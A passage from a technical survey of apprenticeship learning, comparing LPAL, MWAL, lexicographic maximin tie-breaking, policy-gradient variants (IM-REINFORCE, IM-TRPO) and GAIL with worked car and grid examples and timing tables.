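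In the car example, the solution is w = (½, ½) and v = 6. For actions a and b, the inequality is 6 ≥ 0.6 + 5.4, which holds with equality. For c, it is 6 ≥ 0.3 + 5.4, with a gap of 0.3. An optimal policy for these weights can't use an action with a gap, so x_c = 0. The objective is 6 − 3 = 3, as expected.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, worked out when the dual weights can be read as an estimate of what the expert wants. If the expert is optimal for the true weights, the optimal dual weights are exactly those under which the expert is optimal, including the true weights. If the expert isn't optimal, we can conclude only that the learner's policy is optimal for the dual weights.

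Even with an optimal expert, the dual rarely identifies the true weights. If the car's expert always takes a, every weight on speed from ½ to 1 solves the dual, and the solver returns one of them. If the expert always takes c, the solver returns (½, ½), although c isn't optimal under those weights or any others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the planning program and its dual to study experts like the one that always takes c. It measures how far an occupancy measure falls short of the optimum under each candidate reward.

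Planning for the dual weights alone may not give a maximin policy, just as in the version of the game where the adversary moves first. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use LPAL's program without the expert's term to treat several known objectives fairly. They run into the same problem when they plan from the dual, and solve it by adding a bonus for randomness. LPAL avoids the problem by reading the policy from x, not from w and v.

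### How fast it was

Syed and colleagues compared running times in grid worlds like those of Abbeel and Ng. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30% chance of sending it to a random state. They divided each grid into equal square regions, each with its own feature equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. In each trial they drew random true weights, most of them 0. The expert followed an optimal policy for those weights, and the learners received the expert's exact feature expectations. The times below, for grids with 64 features, are averages in seconds over 10 trials on an ordinary desktop computer. They measure how long each algorithm took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's.

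| Grid | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 114 | 85 | 3,652 | 31 |
| 128 × 128 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

Value iteration and policy iteration are the two classic ways to compute an optimal policy. LPAL was the fastest on every grid, but on the largest it was only 2.5 times as fast as MWAL with policy iteration. From the 128 × 128 grid to the 256 × 256 grid, LPAL's running time grew by a factor of 7.3, compared with 4.8 for MWAL with policy iteration, so the table gives no evidence that LPAL would stay ahead on larger grids. MWAL-Dual took more than eight hours on the largest grid. Syed and colleagues suspect that this is only because it calls the solver in every round, with substantial overhead each time.

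The abstract's claim that LPAL can be up to two orders of magnitude faster than MWAL comes from grids with many features. On the 48 × 48 grid, Syed and colleagues increased the number of regions until each cell had its own feature:

| Features | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 256 | 244 | 150 | 816 | 17 |
| 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16 |
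| 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

With 2,304 features, LPAL was 208 times as fast as MWAL with value iteration. LPAL's running time fell as the number of features rose from 256 to 2,304. Syed and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints may have made the program easier to solve.

Much of that gap seems to come from how they implemented MWAL. Increasing the number of features 36-fold, from 64 to 2,304, made the first two versions take 38 and 40 times as long, although the bound on the number of rounds less than doubles. The work in each round must therefore have grown almost in proportion to the number of features. According to the paper, this is because the value-iteration version evaluates each policy separately for every feature. MWAL-Dual finds the occupancy measure once and calculates all the feature expectations from it, and its time grew by only 43%. The other two versions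 could do the same by solving one system of equations for the visits, which would remove most of the extra time. LPAL would probably still be faster, but not by a factor of 208.

The experts in these tests were optimal, which makes the game value 0, so the tests measure how quickly each algorithm matches the expert and not whether it can do better. With suboptimal experts in the driving simulator, LPAL learned worse policies than MWAL. The 95% target also depends on the true reward, which a real user wouldn't know, so a user of MWAL couldn't tell when the policy had reached the target and would have to run more rounds to be sure. LPAL stops when it reaches the optimum.

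In other experiments, linear programming was the slower approach. In the tests by McMahan and colleagues, the double oracle method was much faster than solving nearly the same program directly. It needed few rounds, and in each one the robot could plan with Dijkstra's algorithm, a very fast shortest-path method. For the related problem of solving systems of equations with maximum and minimum operators, *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (2026) reports that an algorithm using value iteration was about 30 times as fast as one using Gurobi, a leading commercial linear-program solver. Which approach is faster therefore depends on how quickly a specialised planner can solve the problem and how many times the algorithm must call it.

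Worst-case theory doesn't help much in choosing between them. Syed and colleagues give n^3.5 as the typical bound for a solver on a program with n variables and constraints. That is more than 10¹⁶ operations for the 128 × 128 grid, but LPAL took 80 seconds. They noted that policy iteration had no known polynomial bound, and Zhong and Ye (2026) have since proved that there is none, in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. On some problems the standard version, which improves the action in every state at once, needs a number of iterations that grows exponentially with the number of states. Policy iteration was still faster than value iteration on every grid in the 2008 experiments.

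### What LPAL needs to know

LPAL's flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, so the designer must specify how likely each next state is after every action. MWAL needs only a planner and estimates of feature expectations, and both can come from a simulator. For MWAL-Dual, Syed points to versions of value iteration and Q-learning that update occupancy measures directly, and dual Q-learning doesn't require the transition probabilities. LPAL has no equally simple way to avoid needing these probabilities.

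If the transition probabilities are wrong, the agent's actual discounted visits can differ from the solver's x. In the two-state example, if the model assumes that the action of leaving state 1 always works but it fails half the time, the policy that should make 5.5 discounted visits to state 1 makes about 7.1. If the reward is in state 2, the agent earns 2.9 rather than the 4.5 that the program predicts, and nothing in the solution shows the error. The guarantee covers errors in estimating the expert's feature expectations but not errors in the model.

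LPAL also needs a variable for every state-action pair. If a highway simulator records the lane and position of four other cars, with three lanes and twenty positions for each, those cars alone produce about 13 million states. With four actions, the program has more than 50 million variables, and each additional car multiplies that number by 60. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider the exact program intractable for large problems, so they reduce it by searching only among vectors x that are combinations of a few fixed vectors.

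## Why two methods with the same guarantee learn different policies (2008 to 2010)

LPAL has the same guarantee as MWAL, without the regret term, and it was faster in the 2008 timing tests. But when Syed and colleagues gave both methods suboptimal experts in the driving simulator, MWAL learned the better policy every time. This can happen because the guarantee depends only on the feature on which the learner gains least, so two policies can match on that feature and still differ greatly on the others.

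### Three experts in the driving simulator

The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, with the same numbers as in the 2007 driving experiment. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible totals are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others. Each of the three experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre for the other two. The last three columns give the value of each policy, averaged over 10,000 random weight vectors.

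| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Expert's value | LPAL's value | MWAL's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat the expert in every row, but LPAL's improvement was only 28% to 39% of MWAL's. When all the weight was on the expert's best feature, both methods matched the expert, with values of 10, 5 and 5.

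The scores fit weights drawn separately between 0 and 1, which have a mean of ½. They are too high for weights that add up to 1, which would have a mean of ⅓ and limit any policy's average score to (10 + 5 + 5)/3 = 6.67. The choice between them changes the scale but not the ranking. A policy's average value is its value under the mean weights, so the last three columns are half the sum of the three feature totals, apart from sampling error.

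That makes the test favourable to MWAL, which starts with equal weights, so the policy from its first round already has the highest possible sum. A learner that ignored the experts and planned once for equal weights would have scored at least 9.83 in all three rows, but with no guarantee of matching the expert. MWAL probably scored lower in the "avoid" row because it had to match an expert who never hits another car. The experiment is good evidence that LPAL missed available improvements, but weaker evidence of how much a real user, whose weights may be far from equal, would gain from them.

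### Ties in the linear program

All three experts had the highest possible total on one feature, so the game value v* was 0. LPAL's program then has an optimal value of B = 0, and its optimal solutions are all the policies that do at least as well as the expert on every feature, including the expert's own policy if it is stationary.

Consider a car with one state and two actions. Always taking a gives feature expectations of (10, 2) for speed and safety, and always taking d gives (10, 5). The expert always takes a. Since x_a + x_d = 10, LPAL's constraints reduce to

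B ≤ 0 (speed),

B ≤ 0.3x_d (safety).

B is 0 for every x_d from 0 to 10, so the objective does not distinguish between these policies, even though always taking d is better. A solver that moves from corner to corner might return either action. An interior-point solver tends to end in the middle of a set of tied solutions, and here it would approach x_d = 20/3, which gives (10, 4). Ending in the middle would also explain why LPAL improved on the experts in the simulator, but by less than MWAL did.

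One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. LPAL can return a dominated policy, but never one that another policy beats on every feature, because the other policy's smallest gain would then be larger. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls a policy weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it on every feature, and points out that planning for a single objective can also return a dominated policy when several policies tie on that objective.

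MWAL avoids the tie in this example. Neither the 2007 nor the 2008 paper gives the argument, but it follows from the update rule. Every weight starts at 1, and the algorithm only ever multiplies it by a positive number, so no weight reaches 0. Suppose that π is the best response in some round and that another policy π′ dominates it. Then

w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ[μᵢ(π′) − μᵢ(π)] > 0,

because no term is negative and at least one is positive. But then π was not a best response. Every policy that MWAL picks is therefore undominated, provided that the planner is exact. In the example, d beats a by three times the weight on safety. That weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.30 over 100 rounds, but MWAL picks d in all of them and returns (10, 5). An approximate planner could miss the difference once the weight became small enough.

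This argument applies to the policies from individual rounds but not to the mixture that MWAL returns. Policies with feature expectations of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7) do not dominate one another, but an equal mixture of the first two gives (5, 5), which (7, 7) dominates. MWAL would not return this mixture, because (7, 7) is optimal whenever the weights are nearly equal, but with three features it can return a mixture that is dominated in a similar way.

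### A stricter definition of the best policy

Syed took up the question in the 2010 thesis, starting with a limitation of the maximin objective. A maximin strategy is chosen for its payoff against an opponent who always plays a best response, regardless of how well it would do if the opponent made a mistake. In Syed's example, Rock-Paper-Scissors-Bomb, one player has an extra move, Bomb, that beats everything. Every strategy of the other player loses in the worst case, so every one is a maximin strategy, including always playing rock. But if the opponent forgets about Bomb, always playing rock is easy to beat, while choosing at random among the three moves still earns a draw on average.

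To prefer the random strategy, Syed used a definition that goes back to the game theorist Melvin Dresher. List a strategy's payoffs against each of the opponent's moves and sort them from lowest to highest. A lexicographic maximin strategy makes the lowest payoff as high as possible, then the second lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. With 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, the sorted payoffs are:

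| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Random choice | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The random choice wins at the second position, and the later positions don't matter. (*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the word in another sense, for objectives that the designer ranks by importance. Here the ranking depends on the payoffs.)

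In apprenticeship learning, the opponent's moves are the features and the payoffs are the learner's gains over the expert. The opponent makes a "mistake" when it chooses any weights other than the worst for the learner. Nobody chooses the true weights to hurt the learner, so such mistakes are normal, and the stricter definition is more relevant here than in a game against a skilled opponent.

Syed proves that a lexicographic maximin strategy always exists and that all such strategies have the same payoff against every move. Such a strategy also can't be dominated, because a dominating strategy's sorted list would have at least one higher number and no lower ones. In the two-action example, always taking d has sorted gains of (0, 3) and always taking a has (0, 0), so always taking d is the lexicographic maximin strategy.

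There is some reason to expect multiplicative weights to find these strategies, because the learner seems to work on the features in the right order. If the starting weights are equal, then in any later round, the smaller a feature's gain so far, the more weight it has.

### Where multiplicative weights goes wrong

Syed found a family of games with three rows and four columns in which this reasoning fails. The table shows one of them as a car with a single state, four actions and three features.

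| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Feature 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Feature 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin between actions 3 and 4 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the expert's feature expectations are (4, 4, 4). The first two features add up to 0.8 for every action, so no policy can beat the expert on both, and v* is 0. Tossing the coin between actions 1 and 2 instead gives (4, 4, 8). This is the lexicographic maximin policy, and it doubles the expert's third feature expectation without lowering the other two.

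MWAL begins by alternating between actions 1 and 2, as it should. Each of these rounds brings a gain of 4 on feature 3 and, on average, no gain on the other two, so the weight on feature 3 shrinks. Meanwhile, the weights on features 1 and 2 move slightly apart and back again. When feature 2 has the larger weight, the learner has to choose between actions 2 and 4. Action 4 is better by 0.05 on feature 2, worse by 0.05 on feature 1 and worse by 0.4 on feature 3. It wins as soon as

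0.05(w₂ − w₁) > 0.4w₃.

Once the weight on feature 3 is small enough, the learner alternates between actions 3 and 4. It then gains nothing on feature 3, so the weight on that feature stops shrinking relative to the others but never recovers. The learner copies the expert for the rest of the run.

The results below come from applying this condition with MWAL's own formula for β:

| Rounds | Rounds with action 1 or 2 | Final total for feature 3 |
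|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | about 6,800 | 6.7 |
| 100,000 | about 23,800 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 82,900 | 4.3 |

With 1,000 rounds, MWAL returns the best policy. With a million, it returns a mixture only slightly better than the expert, even though no policy dominates any of the actions it chose. The longer run produces a worse policy here even though the algorithm's guarantee improves with the number of rounds. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only the expert's value when v* = 0.

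Syed's theorem applies to the whole family, for any fixed β and any positive starting weights. It implies that, in the game above, at least one of the sorted payoffs, on the scale of the feature table, stays at least 0.3 from its lexicographic maximin value as the run gets longer. One inequality near the end of the proof is reversed, but the argument above leads to the same conclusion for equal starting weights.

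In the thesis, Syed addresses this by keeping every weight from becoming too small. The modified algorithm, MW(λ), mixes a fraction λ of equal weights into each round's weights before the learner responds. In the example, λ = 0.01 is more than enough to keep the learner on actions 1 and 2 in a run of 10,000 rounds. Syed proves that MW(λ) approaches the lexicographic maximin strategy for this family of games, but the theorem does not cover other games, and its bound is loose. With a million rounds and the best choice of λ, the bound still allows an error of about 0.21 in the third payoff, when the two outcomes to be distinguished differ by 0.4. Syed writes that a later chapter will apply MW(λ) to reinforcement learning, but none of the experiments there use it.

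### When the last policy is good enough

Ordinary multiplicative weights does find the lexicographic maximin strategy if the payoffs under that strategy are all different. Syed proves this for any β close enough to 1, and β must be closer to 1 when the gaps between payoffs are smaller. The result applies to the policy from the last round, so the learner doesn't have to pick a policy at random or convert a mixture of policies into a single one through occupancy measures.

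The proof takes the features one at a time. Because the learner's smallest gain is strictly below the others, the weight on that feature eventually exceeds every other weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. From some round on, every best response must maximize the learner's gain on that feature. The remaining choices tie on this feature, so the other weights determine which is best. Those weights evolve as they would in a smaller game without the first feature, so the same argument applies to the second-smallest gain, and so on.

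Syed shows that the condition holds only if some deterministic policy is lexicographic maximin and the adversary's only optimal strategy is to put all the weight on a single feature. It therefore never holds when the learner has to randomise. It fails in the original car example because the half-and-half policy gains 3 on both features.

The condition also fails whenever the designer includes both a feature and its negation. Every maximin policy, including the lexicographic one, then has a gain of 0 on both, so two of the sorted gains are equal. A designer who includes both because they are unsure of even one feature's sign loses the guarantee for the last policy and has to use the average.

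None of these theorems establishes why MWAL did better in the simulator. The 2008 paper says only that LPAL does not break ties well and that MWAL's guarantee may be stronger than anyone had proved. In the thesis, Syed notes that only MWAL has the lexicographic properties and writes, "we speculate that this accounts for the difference".

The scores offer some support for the lexicographic maximin explanation. A car that drives at medium speed, hits nobody and stays on the road has feature totals of 7.5, 5 and 5. Half their sum is 8.75, and MWAL scored 8.76 with the "avoid" expert. According to Syed, medium is the fastest speed at which the car can always avoid crashes without leaving the road. Within the precision of the rounded figures, this makes it the lexicographic maximin policy for that expert. But the policy is also undominated, and the simpler fact that MWAL's weights are always positive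 could explain the result equally well. Separating the two explanations would require testing a problem in which several undominated policies satisfy the guarantee and only one of them is lexicographic maximin.

### Changing the units of a feature

The maximin objective compares gains on different features as if they had a common unit. Syed asks whether a car would drive faster if the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. In the original car example, it would drive more slowly. A learner that takes a with probability p gains 8p − 1 on speed and 7 − 8p on safety. The change of units multiplies the first gain by 1.609, and the two are now equal when

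1.609(8p − 1) = 7 − 8p.

The solution is now p ≈ 0.41 instead of 0.5. In the old units, the learner gains 2.3 on speed and 3.7 on safety, instead of 3 on each. The same speed gain is a larger number in the new units, so the adversary shifts weight to safety, and the learner responds by trading some speed for safety.

Both policies beat the expert under every allowed weighting, so the basic guarantee holds whichever units are chosen, but the units determine how the learner divides its improvement between the features. Park and colleagues use this effect deliberately in multi-objective reinforcement learning. They solve the max-min problem repeatedly with different scale factors, and each solution is another point on the boundary of what is achievable. A designer who picks units therefore picks one of these trade-offs, perhaps without noticing.

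A lexicographic maximin policy is safe from some of these changes. Syed's Theorem 5.10 says that it remains a maximin policy if two conditions hold:

- All the features that tie for the smallest gain change units in the same way.
- Every other feature's gain is still larger than theirs afterwards.

Suppose the expert in the four-action example has a fifth action, worth 0.2 on every feature, and always takes it. The game value is then 2. A coin toss between actions 3 and 4 gains (2, 2, 2), and a coin toss between actions 1 and 2 gains (2, 2, 6), so both are maximin policies. If the designer now halves the numbers for feature 3, the gains become (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 3). Only the second, which is the lexicographic maximin policy, still guarantees 2. It would keep that guarantee as long as the designer divided feature 3 by no more than three.

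The theorem doesn't cover the switch to kilometres, because speed and safety tie for the smallest gain there and only speed changes. When v* = 0, the theorem isn't needed, because multiplying a gain by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The policies that do at least as well as the expert on every feature are then the same in any units, so LPAL would have had the same tied policies in the driving experiment whatever units Syed and colleagues had used. The units can still affect which of the tied policies is lexicographic maximin, since the later steps compare gains on the remaining features.

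### Breaking the ties with more linear programs

LPAL could find a lexicographic maximin policy by solving a sequence of programs instead of one. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, showed how to do this for a game with an explicit matrix. Dresher's original procedure lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and there can be exponentially many. Miltersen and Sørensen keep the set as a list of linear constraints. In terms of LPAL, the procedure is:

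1. Solve the program for the largest possible smallest gain, B.
2. Find all the features on which the learner can gain more than B without letting any other feature fall below its floor.
3. For the features that can't go higher, make B a permanent floor.
4. Return to step 1 with only the features from step 2, and stop when there are none.

Step 2 can test all the features with one linear program, because if one policy can raise the first feature above B and another can raise the second, a lottery over the two raises both. The excesses over B may be tiny and hard to tell from 0. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid this problem by dropping the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, so that the solver can scale any positive excess up to 1. LPAL has no such probabilities, but multiplying the starting distribution, the expert's totals and the floors by a common free factor has the same effect.

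In the two-action example, the first program gives B = 0. The second shows that safety can go higher but speed can't. The third maximises the gain on safety while keeping speed at the expert's level, which gives x_d = 10 and feature expectations of (10, 5).

Every pass settles at least one feature, so k features need at most 2k programs, each about the size of the original. The driving simulator has three features and needs at most six programs. On the 128 × 128 grid with 64 features, LPAL took 80 seconds, so 128 programs could take nearly three hours, compared with five to seven minutes for MWAL. The actual time would probably be lower, because many features may settle in the same pass and the solver can start each program from the previous solution. If the solver is only approximate, an error in one floor affects all the later steps. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) adapts a different sequence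 of programs for the same objective to approximate solvers.

A designer who only wants to avoid dominated policies can stop after two linear programs. The first is LPAL's own, which gives v*. The second maximises the sum of the gains while keeping each gain at v* or more. No policy dominates the solution, because a dominating policy would satisfy the same constraints and have a larger sum. The solution may not be lexicographic maximin, but no other maximin policy could score higher on the random weights of the 2008 experiment, because that score depends only on the sum. By that measure, one extra program would have been enough to close the gap with MWAL.

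When both players of a zero-sum game use lexicographic maximin strategies, they form a proper equilibrium. This is Roger Myerson's 1978 refinement of the Nash equilibrium, in which players may make mistakes but are much less likely to make the ones that lower their payoff more. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, extended their method to zero-sum games with several moves and hidden information. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in general when the players choose from regions described by linear constraints. The learner in apprenticeship learning chooses from such a region, but the result doesn't prevent the procedure above from working, because the learner's side of the problem ranks only the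 adversary's k features, not the enormous number of policies.

Nobody seems to have tested the sequence of programs in apprenticeship learning. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) used LPAL as a baseline, but solved a single program and allowed weights of either sign. With such weights, every maximin policy matches the expert on every feature, so all the tied policies have the same value under every allowed reward. Such a comparison can't show whether breaking ties would help.

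## Policy gradients and neural networks in place of exact planning (2016)

MWAL solves a complete planning problem in every round, and LPAL needs a variable for every state-action pair. Neither can be run exactly when the state is a list of several hundred continuous sensor readings, because there are infinitely many states. MWAL could use an approximate planner, since its theorem allows for a planning error of ε_P, but the size of that error is unknown in a large problem. Ho and colleagues kept the game but replaced exact planning with small, repeated changes to the parameters of a policy of fixed form, such as a neural network, to improve its worst-case margin over the expert.

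### Following the slope of the worst-case margin

Write θ for the parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. The learner tries to maximise

F(θ) = min over w of [w·μ(π_θ) − w·μ_E].

Ho and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the signs. The allowed weights can be the ones Syed and Schapire use, or they can be positive or negative with a limit on the length of w, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

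Let w̃ be the weights that give the minimum at the current θ. The gradient, which is the direction in which F rises fastest, is

∇F(θ) = ∇[w̃·μ(π_θ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first line can treat w̃ as fixed because w̃ is already at a minimum, so a small shift in it has no first-order effect on F. The expert's term does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. The second line is the standard policy-gradient formula, where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward, under w̃·φ, of taking action a in state s and following π_θ from then on. Following this gradient makes actions more likely if they lead to high discounted reward. The formula does not contain the transition probabilities, so the learner can estimate the gradient from recorded runs.

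Ho and colleagues call the resulting algorithm IM-REINFORCE. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Average the discounted features along them, and compare the result with the expert's averages to find w̃.
3. Estimate the gradient from the same trajectories.
4. Move θ a short distance in that direction.

Step 2 needs no search. With Syed and Schapire's weights, all the weight goes to the feature on which the learner has gained least. With Abbeel and Ng's weights, w̃ points from the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's, as in the projection algorithm.

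In the car example, suppose the policy takes a with probability 0.7 and b otherwise. Its gains are 4.6 on speed and 1.4 on safety, so w̃ puts all the weight on safety and the gradient makes a less likely. Once the probability of a falls below 0.5, speed becomes the worse feature and the gradient makes a more likely again. If each step changes the probability by 0.01, the policy ends up within 0.01 of the half-and-half policy and guarantees a margin of at least 2.92. Unlike MWAL, which changes the weights gradually and lets the learner replan completely in each round, this method sets the weights to the worst case at every step and changes the policy gradually. The learner therefore ends with one stationary policy and doesn't have to choose among several at random.

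However, policy gradients have the same problem with ties as LPAL. In the two-action example, where a and d are equally fast but d is safer, the learner's gain on speed is always 0 and its gain on safety is never negative. The gradient therefore depends only on speed, and it is zero because every policy is equally fast. A learner that starts by taking each action half the time stays at (10, 3.5), although always taking d would give (10, 5).

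### Limiting the size of each step

The gradient estimate is very noisy. Ho and colleagues found that IM-REINFORCE could be extremely slow or diverge if the steps were too large. Their second version, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one step.

From trajectories of the current policy π₀, IM-TRPO estimates how the feature expectations would change under a nearby policy π_θ:

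ψ(θ) = E[(π_θ(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1) μ(π₀ | s, a)].

The average is over the discounted visits of π₀, and μ(π₀ | s, a) is the expected feature total after taking a in s. If the new policy takes an action 10% more often in some state, each recorded visit to that pair adds a tenth of the features that followed. The learner then solves

maximise over θ the minimum over w of w·(μ(π₀) + ψ(θ) − μ_E)

subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between π₀ and π_θ, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The worst weights depend on θ, so the algorithm recomputes them for every candidate policy, but it can reuse the same trajectories each time.

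The limit is necessary because ψ does not account for the new policy visiting different states. Ho and colleagues prove that a related procedure, which penalises the maximum KL divergence over all states, never reduces the worst-case margin. Computing that maximum is infeasible in large problems, so IM-TRPO uses the average over sampled states, and the proof does not apply to it.

### What the learner loses

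LPAL finds the best possible policy because its problem is linear in the occupancy measure. The same problem is generally not convex in θ, so Ho and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change to θ can improve.

Suppose a car passes two junctions that its sensors cannot tell apart, so it turns left with the same probability q at both. Turning left twice earns 1, turning right twice earns 2, and one turn each way earns nothing. The expected reward is

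q² + 2(1 − q)²,

and its slope is 6q − 4. A learner that starts at q = 0.9 is on the rising side, so it moves to q = 1 and earns 1. It never finds the policy worth 2, because everything between the two is worse.

MWAL's guarantee, a margin of v* minus a known error, therefore no longer holds. The user can still test the final policy. If its gains over the expert are all 0 or more, apart from sampling error, it is at least as good as the expert under every allowed weighting, whether or not it is a local optimum. But the user can't tell how much better another policy could be, because MWAL's upper bound on v* requires an optimal plan.

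### Grids, moving targets and a highway

Ho and colleagues compared the local optima found by IM-REINFORCE with LPAL's policies on grids of 64 by 64 cells, using Syed and Schapire's weights. IM-REINFORCE's policies achieved at least 98% of the value of LPAL's. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes, while LPAL averaged 10. The test was easy because IM-REINFORCE used value iteration to compute exact gradients and every state had its own parameters. Local optima like the one at the junctions arise when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

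The other experiments used neural networks and weights of either sign, so they tested how well the learner matched the expert. In one set, an agent with 27, 52 or 102 sensor readings had to catch some coloured targets and avoid others. The learners had 25 demonstrations and 100 rounds of training. IM-TRPO's policies had costs only 2.4 to 4.5 above the expert's, and the number of sensors made little difference. IM-REINFORCE's costs were around 228 above the expert's. A round of IM-TRPO took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as ordinary TRPO with a known cost function, so finding the worst weights added almost no time.

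For a highway simulator, the policy received 610 numbers, mostly distances to road edges and other cars over five time steps. IM-TRPO learned three human driving styles:

| Style | Human speed (km/h) | Learner's speed (km/h) | Human time behind / in front (s) | Learner's time behind / in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 147.8 | 3.5 / 16.7 | 4.2 / 9.2 |
| Evasive | 149.5 | 110.4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | 4.6 / 3.9 |
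| Tailgater | 115.3 | 97.6 | 99.5 / 7.0 | 71.4 / 12.3 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the behaviour resembled the demonstrations qualitatively and quantitatively. That is generous for the evasive driver, since the learner's speed was 26% lower than the demonstrator's. But the learner could not use a table of states and had no model of how the other cars moved.

### A trained classifier instead of a list of features

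The designer still had to choose the features, and the learner could still do worse than the expert if the list left out an important one. Later in 2016, Ho and Ermon replaced the features with a neural network that learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), solves

min over π of max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))],

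where D(s, a) is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the learner, and each expectation is a discounted total over a run. (The full version adds an optional bonus for randomness.) The training alternates between a gradient step for the classifier and a TRPO step for the policy, with log D as the cost. The learner pays less for state-action pairs that look like the expert's.

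Against a fixed policy with occupancy measure x, the best classifier is

D(s, a) = x(s, a)/(x(s, a) + x_E(s, a)),

where x_E is the expert's occupancy measure. With that classifier, the objective equals a standard distance between x and x_E, up to a constant, and the distance is 0 only if the two are identical. Ho and Ermon then use the 2008 theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to one policy, so a perfect solution reproduces the expert.

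In the car example, the expert always takes c and the half-and-half policy never does, so the classifier identifies that policy every time. Training then moves the learner from a policy worth 6 to the expert's policy, which is worth 3. The designer has no way to specify in GAIL that speed and safety are good. But in the version where the designer forgot about smoothness, GAIL would have avoided the loss by copying c.

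### An imitator and a judge

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reads Abbeel and Ng's method as the same kind of contest. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Hugh is the expert, Arthur is the learner who tries to pass for Hugh, and Eva is the judge who tries to tell them apart. Arthur corresponds to the planner and Eva to the support vector machine that finds the weights. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Eva gets 1 and Arthur −1 if she guesses correctly, and the reverse if she doesn't, so their game is zero-sum.

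Eva could train only against Arthur's latest policy, but Christiano warns that the two might then cycle forever, with Eva losing every time. The car example shows how this can happen when each side gives a best response to the other's last move. If all the weight is on safety, the learner picks b. The weight then moves to speed, the learner picks a, and the weight moves back to safety. Neither policy alone guarantees more than −1. Averaging the two gives the right answer in the symmetric example only because a and b need equal probability there. In the asymmetric version, the average guarantees 2 however long the loop runs, while MWAL's mixture approaches 17/7 (about 2.43).

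Christiano therefore prefers multiplicative weights, which he describes as training against all the strategies so far, equally weighted, with an extra reward for unpredictability. For MWAL this can be made exact. If X(i) is the total rescaled payoff on feature i so far, the next weights are those that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ X(i) − H(w)/ln(1/β),

where H(w) = −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ is the entropy of the weights. The sum counts every earlier policy equally, and the entropy term stops the weights from jumping to a single feature. IM-REINFORCE does let them jump, but it avoids the loop in the car example by moving the policy only a short way each time.

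Christiano also considers a learner that can't do everything the expert can. Suppose Hugh, the human expert, sometimes collects a star in a video game, which Arthur cannot learn to do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human, and Arthur then chases stars and scores few points. Syed and Schapire's proof that v* is never negative assumes that the learner can choose any policy, including one as good as the expert's. A neural network may be unable to represent such a policy, or training may fail to find one. If stars remain the feature on which the learner is furthest behind, IM-REINFORCE keeps all the weight on them, and the learner isn't rewarded for raising its score. Christiano proposes that Hugh adapt, for example by playing well without collecting stars.

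Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* calls a learner conservative if it must do at least as well as the expert under every preference in some large class, and argues that this effectively forces it to imitate the expert closely. That is true when weights can have either sign, but not with Syed and Schapire's nonnegative weights, because the half-and-half policy meets the same standard without ever taking the expert's action.

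### GAIL against the game-theoretic baseline

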